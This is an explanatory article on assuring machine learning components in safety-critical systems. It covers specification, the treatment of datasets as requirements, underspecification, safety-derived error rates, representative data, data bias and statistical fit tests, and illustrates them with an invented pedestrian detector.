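# Explanation, representative data and verification in assuring machine learning systems

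## What assuring a machine learning system involves

In machine learning, an algorithm derives a program's behaviour from examples, instead of a programmer writing it as instructions. Engineers use it for tasks that are hard to describe in written rules, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image or a tumour in an X-ray. In a car, an aircraft or a hospital, a wrong output can injure someone, so the makers of such a system have to show that it is acceptable for its intended use before putting it into service. Engineers call this work assurance. For machine learning, it depends on a specification of what the system must do, data that represent the conditions of use, verification that the system meets its specification, and explanations of how it reaches its outputs.

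### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning starts from examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the answer the system should give. For a pedestrian detector, the input is a camera image and the label is whether the image contains a pedestrian. Engineers choose a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters (a neural network can have millions). A training algorithm then changes the parameters step by step until the model's outputs are close to the labels. The task is called classification if the label is a category and regression if it is a quantity, such as a distance. Offline learning, in which training ends before the system enters service, is the simplest arrangement to certify.

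Closeness needs a measure. A loss function L sets a penalty for each wrong output, and training looks for parameters that make the average penalty over the N training examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its label. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The true risk is the average penalty over all the cases that the system could meet in use. Nobody can compute it, because that would require knowing exactly how often each case occurs. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) state in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that, for an average over a dataset to approximate the true risk well, the examples must be independent random draws from the same distribution as the cases in use. They also warn that safety engineers mean something different by "risk". The usual loss functions give a missed pedestrian the same penalty as a false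 alarm, although the missed pedestrian could be run over.

A model can score well on its training examples by fitting quirks that do not recur in new data. Engineers therefore divide their data into three sets. The training algorithm uses the training set to fit the model's parameters. Engineers use the validation set, which the algorithm does not fit, to compare candidate models and choose settings such as the size of the network. They hold back the test set until the design is final, and the score on it estimates how well the model will do on new cases. If an engineer looks at the test score, changes the model and tests again, the model begins to fit the test set too, and the estimate becomes too optimistic.

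Safety engineers have stricter requirements for the final check. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) call for engineers to produce the verification set independently of the training set, though it may include cases chosen for a particular verification aim. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also requires independent testers to verify the model before deployment. These precautions prevent the model from being fitted to the data used to verify it, but they don't address gaps that both sets share, such as missing night scenes when the camera crew never filmed at night.

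*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an exception to the rule of separate sets. It deals with neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where lookup tables already hold the right answer for every point in a finite set of inputs. No such tables exist for images of pedestrians. The network only has to compress the tables with as little loss as possible, so training, validation and testing can all use the same data, and the check covers every point.

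### Why a model is harder to check than a program

In ordinary safety-critical software, an inspector can trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves, or start from a requirement and find its code and test. Jama Software's *Live Traceability for Airborne Systems Development* describes the links required by DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. System requirements lead to high-level software requirements, which lead to low-level requirements, which lead to source code and test cases.

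Requirements cannot be traced all the way down to the implementation of a trained model. The source code of a pedestrian detector is a general routine for multiplying and adding numbers, and would look much the same if the network recognised road signs instead. Its parameter values, learned from the data, make it detect pedestrians, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Test coverage is also less informative. Testers of ordinary software measure what share of the instructions or branches their tests have run. In a neural network, as Delseny and colleagues point out, most inputs run the same code, so almost any single image can reach full coverage while revealing very little about whether the model is right. Bostanov, Abdelhamid and Holzapfel, engineers at the Technical University of Munich, list traceability, explainability and coverage among the major incompatibilities between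 machine learning and the existing standards for certifying airborne systems.

Machine learning also differs from conventional software in how it is developed. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) contrast conventional development, which moves in order from requirements through design and code to tests, with machine learning, in which developers repeatedly train, measure and refine a model until its performance satisfies them. Along the way, they make choices that matter for safety. A detector may mistake a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus for a pedestrian (a false positive) or miss a real pedestrian (a false negative). Developers may accept more false positives to get fewer false negatives, and an inspector who reads only the finished code will not see that they made this choice.

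### Assurance, safety cases and the conditions of use

McDermid and colleagues describe assurance as "justified confidence". More fully, it is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Ashmore and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the evidence that supports a safety argument. The two senses are compatible because the evidence justifies the confidence.

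A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as test results. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes the broader idea of an assurance case, which can cover security as well as safety. It also cites work on machine learning for pedestrian detection at crossings and on SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians.

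People easily confuse verification and validation, two of the checks behind a safety case. Verification checks, by testing or proof, that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification captures what people want. Suppose a specification requires a detector to find adults but omits children. A detector that finds every adult passes verification, and only validation can reveal the omission. Machine learning engineers also use "validation" for the repeated scoring of a model during training, hence the term "validation set". Ashmore and colleagues note the conflicting uses in a footnote.

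A safety case must also state the conditions under which each of its claims holds. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system's makers intend it to work. The idea comes from automated driving, where it includes geography, weather and time of day, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended it to any AI-based system. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, split the domain into parameters with their ranges, such as a car's speed, and the relations between those parameters, such as how the tightest possible turn depends on speed. Experts can often write down the ranges, but the relations are much harder to specify, and nearly impossible to define in advance when they depend on something like the weather.

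Their remedy is to derive the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point with a score αᵢ that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the scores as

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

and counts x as inside the domain when α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. A condition that nobody recorded therefore falls outside, unless it lies close enough to recorded ones. The method also merges near-duplicate records before it starts, so the shape of the domain does not depend on how often each condition occurred. A domain can thus include night driving and leave open whether night makes up a hundredth of the driving or half of it.

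How often a detector encounters obstacles matters a great deal for safety, as a rough calculation by Delseny and colleagues shows. A detector that fails on one obstacle in a thousand fails about 0.06 times per hour in a city, where it encounters an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, where it encounters one every hour. By comparison, the rules for large transport aircraft allow the loss of a function as critical as flight control at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour.

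### From requirements to deployment

Delseny and colleagues lay out the development of a system with a machine learning component in ten stages:

1. **Safety assessment.** Engineers identify how the system could fail and how severe each failure would be.
2. **System architecture.** They decide how the learned component sits among the other parts, and what will contain its errors.
3. **Safety requirements.** The component receives its share of the requirements, and a level of rigour that rises with the severity of failure.
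4. **Component specification.** Engineers refine the requirements until someone can build from them.
5. **Data selection and validation.** They choose the data and check that it has the qualities they need.
6. **Model selection, training and verification.** They train a model and run the first checks on it.
7. **Implementation.** The model moves to its final hardware and software.
8. **Component verification.** Engineers check the finished component against its requirements.
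9. **Integration.** The component joins the rest of the system, and testing continues there.
10. **Operation and maintenance.** The system enters service, and its operators maintain, repair and update it.

Real projects often return to earlier steps in this list. Ashmore and colleagues use four broader stages (data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment) and draw them as a spiral, because engineers may have to collect more data or retrain the model after a failed check. Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down one arm and testing coming up the other. A 2020 project by EASA and the company Daedalean changed the V to a W to include machine learning. The work continues after deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* places a monitor in the running system to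 check that the design assumptions still hold.

### Four properties from a 2021 white paper

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, the source of the ten stages, is a white paper that appeared in March 2021. Its authors formed the certification working group of DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French-Canadian research programme, at the technology institute IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse. They came mostly from industry, including Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault and the railway company SNCF, along with public bodies such as the aerospace laboratory ONERA. They limited themselves to offline supervised learning and asked what properties a system of this kind should possess before anyone certifies it. Delseny and colleagues arrived at eight, of which four concern the specification, the data, explanation and verification:

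- **Specifiability** is how far a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely.
- **Data quality** is how far the data "are free of defects and possess desired features".
- **Explainability** is how far people can come to understand the behaviour of a model.
- **Verifiability** is the ability to evaluate an implementation of requirements and determine whether it meets them.

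The other four are auditability, maintainability, resilience and robustness. The group agreed on its definitions through discussion, consulting the literature and existing standards, and considered the eight properties necessary but not sufficient. The properties reflect the judgment of experienced engineers and provide a useful shared vocabulary, but nobody has shown by experiment that a system with all eight is safe.

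The definitions also depend on one another. Verification needs requirements to check against. "Desired features" means little until someone has said what the data are for, and the group goes further by treating the dataset itself as part of the specification. Strength at one stage can make up for weakness at another. If engineers could fully prove the top-level requirements at stage 8, the group would consider relaxing some of the earlier stages. It would even accept a black box, a model whose inner workings nobody can read, if neither the safety assessment nor the specification calls for an explanation. Formal rules have been slow to appear. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), guidelines for machine learning in aeronautical systems, was still a draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026.

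### Two questions and an invented detector

This raises two questions. The first is how specification, data, explanation and verification depend on one another, and how much a weakness in one undermines the rest. The second is whether the failure of a method for explaining a model is evidence of a fault in the training data. Poor data could be the cause, since a model trained on few night scenes may behave erratically at night, and erratic behaviour may be hard to explain. But an explanation can also fail because the method is crude or the task is complicated, and then the data may be sound.

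A hypothetical example, with invented figures, illustrates both questions. A manufacturer builds a camera-based pedestrian detector for a car whose operational design domain includes driving by day and by night. Its engineers train the model on 10,000 labelled images and keep a separate test set. Night scenes make up 1% of the training set and 1% of the test set, but 10% of the scenes the car encounters in operation. Because the two datasets have the same proportion of night scenes, an engineer who compares only the datasets will not notice that both underrepresent night driving.

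## Specification when training data stands in for requirements

Engineers can write the requirements for a brake controller before anyone builds it, but they cannot do this for a pedestrian detector. People recognise pedestrians easily, but nobody can state the rule they use in terms of pixel values, which are the detector's only input. If somebody could, a programmer would write the rule as code instead of training a model. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, note that the inability to write clear requirements is the reason to use machine learning. The conditions of use are also hard to specify. Engineers can set limits on a vehicle's speed or on the weather, but they have no comparable way to list everything a camera might see. According to Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical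 Machine Learning*, engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operating domain.

### Defining a pedestrian

Delseny and colleagues show the difficulty by trying to write the requirement down. They start from the Merriam-Webster definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot". Read literally, this excludes people in wheelchairs, whom the car must also avoid. Using "person" instead would include them, but the specification must then define "person". The dictionary definition is "human", which is no easier to find in an image. Each definition replaces one word with another that is supposed to be simpler, without ever reaching something a machine can measure.

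The wheelchair problem is an ordinary specification mistake. The white paper concedes in a footnote that the first wording may simply be invalid, and a reviewer could correct it. Rewording would not fix the problem with "person", which is already the right word but relies on people sharing the concept. Delseny and colleagues accept that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but they think it matters more in machine learning because the gap between the concept in the requirement and the data that reach the system is so wide.

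### The dataset as part of the specification

Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian can still point to examples, and a labelled dataset does that thousands of times over. From this, Delseny and colleagues argue that the dataset belongs to the specification. Their argument has five steps:

1. The written requirements for such a task are incomplete.
2. The training data fill the gap, and are sometimes the only way to express the intended function.
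3. The data may also introduce behaviour that nobody expected.
4. The dataset is therefore part of the specification.
5. It must therefore meet the standards that engineers apply to requirements, including correctness, completeness and consistency.

The pedestrian example supports step 1 well. Step 3 fits less well, because a specification states what people want, and unexpected behaviour is by definition something they did not ask for. Such behaviour is a good reason to control a dataset as strictly as a specification, but a weaker reason to call it one. The practical conclusion in step 5 holds whether or not the dataset counts as a specification.

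A specification is much harder to make complete with examples than with words, so Delseny and colleagues regard representative data as necessary for a complete specification. A written requirement to detect pedestrians "by day and by night" covers every night scene. The invented manufacturer's 10,000 training images include only 100 night scenes, and if all 100 show lit streets, the dataset leaves out unlit roads.

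*A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) also lists "data as requirements" as one approach for autonomous vehicles, alongside natural language, user stories, diagrams and formal methods. Delseny and colleagues go further and suggest that the model's structure and parameters could also count as detailed requirements. That goes too far if the parameters are the ones training produced, because every model matches its own parameters.

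### Whether the data can be wrong

A similar objection applies to the dataset. Suppose the annotators never label wheelchair users as pedestrians. A detector that ignores wheelchair users then matches the labels for them. If the dataset defines the right answer, the detector is correct to ignore them, and the labels cannot be wrong because there is no independent standard to judge them by.

The objection defeats anyone who treats the dataset as the whole specification, but Delseny and colleagues call it only a part. A written requirement to detect every person still applies, and a reviewer who compares the labels with it will find the error. But Delseny and colleagues also judge data quality against the specification while counting the data as part of it, which is circular in cases the written part doesn't cover. For example, an annotator can't tell from the word "person" how to label someone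 who is mostly hidden behind a parked van. Only validation can settle such cases, and it requires a standard from outside the dataset.

*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, a position paper, proposes a method for extracting a widely accepted benchmark for a hard-to-specify concept such as "pedestrian". Engineers can use the benchmark to look for gaps in the dataset and the trained model. The benchmark can have gaps too, but it is less likely to repeat the mistakes of the project's own camera crew and annotators because they did not produce it.

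### Behaviour that nobody asked for

In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began looking for a minimum set of properties that would justify certifying any product that had them all. By 2019, as Delseny and colleagues report, it had settled on three "overarching properties":

- **Intent:** the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation performs those defined functions correctly under foreseeable operating conditions.
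- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Harmful accidental learning most directly violates innocuity. Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in the training images are on pavements, and the detector learns to discount human figures in the road. This behaviour violates innocuity because it was not required and could kill someone. It also violates correctness, because the detector misses people it should find under the written requirement. Accidentally learned behaviour with no effect on safety, such as slightly higher confidence about people with umbrellas, would violate neither property.

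The diagnosis changes if the dataset counts as part of the specification. Someone could then argue that the images specify the habit, so the detector is behaving as specified. The violated property would then be intent, because the defined function is not the one people wanted. The danger on the road is the same, but the data needs fixing rather than the model.

All of this assumes that somebody notices the learned behaviour. Delseny and colleagues list as an open problem how to identify behaviour that training has added, assess its effect on safety, and decide whether to accept it. They also consider the three properties too abstract to use for certification without further detail.

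### Equal scores, different behaviour

Unwanted behaviour can appear even when the data contain no error. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly at Google, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. If that score is the only criterion, arbitrary details of the training process decide which of these models the engineers get. One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training, including the starting values of the parameters.

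They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the model's intended use. In one such conflict, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the label in those images, so any model that scored as well as possible would have used it. With underspecification, identically trained models differ from one another.

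To look for such differences, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random seed. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test images, on heavily corrupted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
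|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

All the copies share the weakness seen in the large drops in average accuracy. The evidence of underspecification is the spread in the last column, which is more than twenty times as large for pixelated images as for ordinary ones. An engineer could not have used accuracy on ordinary images to choose the copies that do better on corrupted ones, because the team found no reliable correlation between the two. On average, two copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

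The team found a similar pattern in a model that detects eye disease from retinal images. Ten copies of the model varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Their evidence from skin photographs was weaker. Only one of the four skin types showed more variation than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03), and they called that result exploratory.

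These figures describe models from 2020. Size alone had not removed the problem, since a larger model with 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images still had a spread of 1.9 points under altered contrast. According to later work by Guerin and colleagues, which Dario and colleagues summarise, a model may handle some inputs unlike its training data and fail on others that resemble it. Distance from the training data is therefore only a rough guide to where a particular model will fail.

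Two candidates for the invented detector could have the same test score even though one is more dangerous in operation. Suppose each misses 2% of pedestrians in a correctly labelled test set. The first misses 2% both by day and by night. The second misses 1.6% by day and 41.6% by night, but its overall miss rate is still 2% because only 1% of the test scenes are at night. In operation, where 10% of scenes are at night, the second candidate's miss rate rises to 5.6%, assuming pedestrians are equally common by day and by night.

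D'Amour and colleagues propose that engineers specify what else the application requires and design a separate stress test for each of these requirements, because success on one test was often a poor predictor of success on another. The extra requirements need not reduce ordinary performance. In a preliminary experiment, a model for predicting kidney injury did just as well on the standard test after the team removed time-of-day information it might have misused.

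### Requirements set by human sight

Hu and colleagues offer a way to write such requirements without defining the object. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision about it, the change should not affect the model's decision either. For example, frost on a photograph of a car should not change the model's decision as long as people can still see the car.

To turn this into a test, they needed a measure of how much an image has changed. They started from visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the changed image looks as good as the original. Their measure of visual change is

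Δv = 1 − VIF

and they set it to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. They then used a checklist of computer vision hazards to select eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered contrast.

About 2,000 people took part in the experiments. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant had to say whether it contained a car. For each kind of change, the team looked for the value of Δv at which human accuracy was significantly lower than on the original images. On ImageNet photographs, that limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for colour jitter, a random shift in colours. The requirement for frost is therefore that a model must be at least as accurate on images with Δv up to 0.84 as on the originals. A companion requirement is checked by comparing the model's answers before and after the change, which needs no labels.

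ResNet-50 failed both requirements for noise. Its estimated loss of accuracy was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The test requires 95% confidence that there is no loss, but the upper limit was about 1.5 points, so a loss could not be ruled out. This is a sensible standard for a safety check, but failing it does not show that noise made the model worse.

The limits can be reused for new images from the same distribution, but not for other kinds of image. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. A manufacturer would have to repeat the human experiment with images like those from its own cameras. The requirements are also relative to a model's performance on the original images. A model that recognises only a third of the originals passes if it recognises a third of the changed ones, so engineers still have to decide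 how accurate the model must be.

### Requirements derived from system safety

That figure can come from the safety assessment of the whole system. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) gives the example of a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can alert the crew. Because the pilots are also looking out, the assessment rates a failed alert as minor, and aviation guidance allows a failure of that severity once per thousand flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and gives the sign detector a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation.

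The detector has time to examine 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. Pai's rule confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so the detector fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent of one another, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one sign in ten images can therefore satisfy a much stricter requirement on the system.

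The result depends heavily on misses being independent, which does not hold for successive frames from one camera. Glare that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, a miss rate of 0.1 gives a failure probability of 0.1, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the assumption is false and uses it only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify the detector on realistic, correlated sequences, against the system-level limit as well as the rate per image. Without that check, meeting the rate per image would be weak evidence that the system is safe. The derivation also leaves out false alarms.

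Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempt the same kind of derivation for a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane. They start from a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and derive requirements for the lane detector, including a recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910 and a precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995. One step relies on judgment. Their model of how errors persist from frame to frame gave a minimum accuracy of 0.973, but after considering other safeguards and test results, they chose 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. An auditor can at least see where they relaxed the figure and ask whether the safeguards justify it.

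Neither derivation removes the need for examples, because someone must label the signs and lane markings before anyone can count a miss. Pai calculates that estimating the sign detector's error rate to within 0.012 would take at least 26,393 independent samples. Even that many would give the wrong error rate if they came from a different distribution than the scenes the aircraft will encounter.

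## What it means for training data to be representative

Engineers who want their samples to match the conditions of use usually ask for "representative" data. The word has several meanings, and a dataset can satisfy one and fail another. In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on how people use the word. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, take six usages from the early papers, and *Statistics and language* counts nine common usages in the whole series. One usage is simply praise. For example, the makers of a 2021 dataset of time-sensitive questions wrote that it represented all possible information of that kind, and the only reason they gave was that they had drawn it from large Wikipedia passages.

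### Miniatures, coverage and typical cases

A sample is a miniature of a population if it has the same proportions. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed samples of this kind to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, when official statisticians preferred complete counts, and some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Delseny and colleagues use "representative" in this sense, requiring a sample to contain the population's key characteristics in similar proportions. A miniature of the invented car's driving would have 10% night scenes.

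Coverage requires at least one case from every relevant part of the population, whatever the proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare it to Noah's Ark. A dataset with 20 images of every combination of light and weather covers those conditions, even if some rarely occur.

People also call a case representative when they think it is typical. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Helen and Robert Lynd wanted to study a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They also preferred one with few Black or foreign-born residents, admitted that this made it unusual, and left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. A pedestrian dataset made up of typical cases would likewise show adults walking upright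 on pavements in daylight and leave out wheelchair users and people lying in the road.

No sample can match its population in every respect, because there are too many characteristics to check and the proportions would also have to match for every combination of them. In 2020, Yang and colleagues tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet, but they could do so for only one attribute at a time because combinations such as race and gender left too few images. A claim that data are representative therefore means little until someone names the population and the characteristics on which they match.

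### Rare but dangerous cases

When a dangerous case is rare, it is hard for a dataset to both match real-world proportions and include enough examples of that case. Suppose that a person lies on an unlit road in one scene out of 100,000. About nine out of ten random samples of 10,000 images would contain no such scene. Engineers might add 500 examples so that the detector learns to handle it, but these would make up nearly 5% of the dataset, almost 5,000 times their share on the road. A dataset that included 500 examples and kept the real proportions would need 50 million images.

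According to Chasalow and Levy, "representation bias" can mean either that a sample has the wrong proportions or that the proportions are right but a small group has too few examples for the model to work well on it. Using one term for both problems hides this conflict, because two engineers could both complain of representation bias in the same dataset and want opposite changes.

Survey statisticians partly solve this by sampling a small group more heavily and then correcting for it with weights. Each case's weight is its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. If both weight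 their results to match the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, both get 90.7%.

Weighting can't make up for cases that are missing from the data. The hypothetical manufacturer could give each of its 100 night images a weight of 10, but if they all show lit streets, the weighted data would still include no unlit streets at night.

A correctly weighted average can also hide poor performance on one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway system must miss no more than one person in 10⁸. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸. With equal numbers of each, the average is about 10⁻⁸, so the system roughly meets the requirement even though it misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock proposes setting the requirement for each group and testing each group separately.

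### Why representativeness can be refuted but not proved

Showing that a sample is a miniature of a population requires comparing the two. Delseny and colleagues conclude that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The makers of a new car face this problem because the journeys it will make have not happened yet.

Refuting the claim that a dataset is a miniature of its population is much easier than proving it, because one mismatched characteristic is enough. If traffic records show that 10% of driving happens at night, a dataset with 1% night scenes is not a miniature, however good it is otherwise. In 2011, Mislove and colleagues concluded that Twitter users did not represent the US population, because their geography, gender and ethnicity did not match. If all three had matched, the users could still have differed from other Americans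 in a way nobody had checked.

### Data bias, and two things that resemble it

Data bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population or relation it stands for. The term is statistical and implies no moral judgment. Four kinds matter most here:

| Kind of data bias | Definition | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Under-sampling of a group | A group has a smaller share of the dataset than of the population | Night scenes make up 1% of the images and 10% of the scenes in use |
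| Covariate shift | Inputs are distributed differently in training and in use, while the relation of input to outcome is the same | The crew filmed in summer, and the car also drives in winter, when people wear heavy coats |
| Labelling error | Labels differ systematically from the truth | Annotators overlook people in dark clothing |
| Spurious correlation | A pattern predicts the label in the dataset but does not hold in use | Nearly every image of a pedestrian also contains a zebra crossing |

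These can overlap. The shortage of night scenes is also a covariate shift, because it changes how often each kind of input occurs but not the correct label for each input.

In concept shift, by contrast, the relation between input and outcome itself varies between groups, places or times, which may be a real feature of the population. Suppose the manufacturer adds a model that predicts from posture whether someone at the kerb is about to step into the road. In one city, 60% of people in a certain posture step out, compared with 20% in another city where drivers rarely stop. A model trained on equal numbers from both cities will predict 40%, which is wrong in each, although the data are accurate and in the right proportions. Concept shift leads to data bias only if engineers use data from one city to represent the other.

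Relations can also change over time. Chasalow and Levy recount how American life insurers in the 1880s paid African American customers two-thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium. The insurers cited higher death rates in the 1870 census and other data, and argued that the difference was permanent. Campaigners replied that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the future. They also argued that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed, an objection that better data could not have resolved.

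An omitted variable is an input that would improve the predictions but that the engineers left out. If the posture model also received the name of the city, it could learn 60% for one city and 20% for the other from the same scenes. The fault lies in the choice of inputs rather than the sample, so collecting more images of the same kind would not help.

### Defining the domain and its target distributions

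Engineers can check a dataset in five steps: define the domain, set a target distribution for each condition, draw a sample, test how well it fits the targets, and check combinations of conditions.

Experts usually define the domain, but Christensen and colleagues have a method that derives it from recorded data. They tested it on two neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. They derived the domains from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then tested each domain on a million new conditions. They already knew the true domains, so they could count the mistakes.

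More than 99% of the conditions that the method placed inside the domain belonged there, compared with 79% (vertical) and 74% (horizontal) if it had accepted everything. However, it included only 59% (vertical) and 46% (horizontal) of the conditions that belonged, at a threshold meant to exclude no more than 10% of conditions like the recorded ones. Because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the true domain, the estimated domain was too small, which is a safer error than making it too large.

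The team also compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. They removed one region of the vertical system's data and checked whether each method would wrongly include it. The hull included 55% of the points in that region, and the new method included 4.2%. The new method's figure fell to 0.55% once the team marked points from the region as outside the domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method identifies where data are dense, and that these areas can include dangerous conditions.

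Engineers need target distributions for a domain before they can check the proportions in their training data. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose basing these distributions on real-world data if available, otherwise on data from a representative simulation, then on an assumption with a physical basis, and finally on expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, engineers should flag the condition as undefined. They should also record the reason for each choice so that an auditor can challenge it.

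### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every scene has the same chance of selection. If 10% of scenes are at night, 10,000 random scenes will include about 1,000 night scenes, with a standard deviation of 30. In a stratified sample, engineers divide the population into groups, such as day and night, then draw at random within each. They can fix the number of night scenes at 1,000, and their estimates are more precise, especially when the groups differ greatly. Cluster sampling takes every scene from randomly chosen groups, such as journeys, and works well only if the groups resemble one another. Experts can also pick cases by hand, which helps find anomalies, but then confidence in the sample depends on their judgment.

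Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the method of selection or the resulting sample should count as representative. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman favoured the method, accepting samples with unequal proportions as long as the statistician knew each case's chance of selection and could correct for it. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends the older view that a representative sample is one balanced on all relevant features.

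Random selection has an important advantage for safety. The statistician Margaret Hogg argued that when a sample matches the population on the characteristics someone has checked, the match is evidence about unchecked characteristics only if the sample is random. An engineer who picks images by hand to match light and weather may, out of habit, pick well-lit streets. However, nobody can draw a random sample of future journeys. The manufacturer could sample at random from a test fleet's recordings, but someone chose the fleet's routes and drivers.

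Sample size matters too. Delseny and colleagues point to a method from ecology, where researchers plot the number of species found against the effort spent and keep sampling until the curve flattens. They also recommend looking for errors that would invalidate a sampling plan, since nobody can fully validate one.

### Testing the fit

The chi-square test compares the number of cases observed in each category with the number expected:

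χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the observed count in category i and Eᵢ is the expected count. The hypothetical manufacturer has 10,000 images. If 10% of scenes in use are at night, the expected counts are 1,000 night images and 9,000 day images, but the observed counts are 100 and 9,900.

| | Observed | Expected | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 1,000 | 810 |
| Day | 9,900 | 9,000 | 90 |
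| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 900 |

The test has one degree of freedom, because the night count fixes the day count. Random sampling would then give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 900 rules out chance. The expected count has to come from outside the manufacturer's data, because a comparison with its test set would have given 0.

On very large datasets, the chi-square test rejects almost everything. Suppose 10.1% of images were taken at night instead of the target 10%. The statistic would be about 0.1 for 10,000 images and about 22 for 1.97 million, so the larger dataset would fail over a difference that hardly matters. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows for each of two collision avoidance systems, the same pair that Christensen and colleagues studied, and the test rejected even a quantity that closely followed its target. The test also assumes independent cases,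 but many of their rows come from successive moments of the same simulated encounter.

They therefore turned to two measures of how large a mismatch is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the target share P(x) of each category with the observed share Q(x):

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

It is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly when a category that should be common is nearly empty. The other measure, Cramér's V, removes the effect of the number of cases n:

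V = √(χ² / n)

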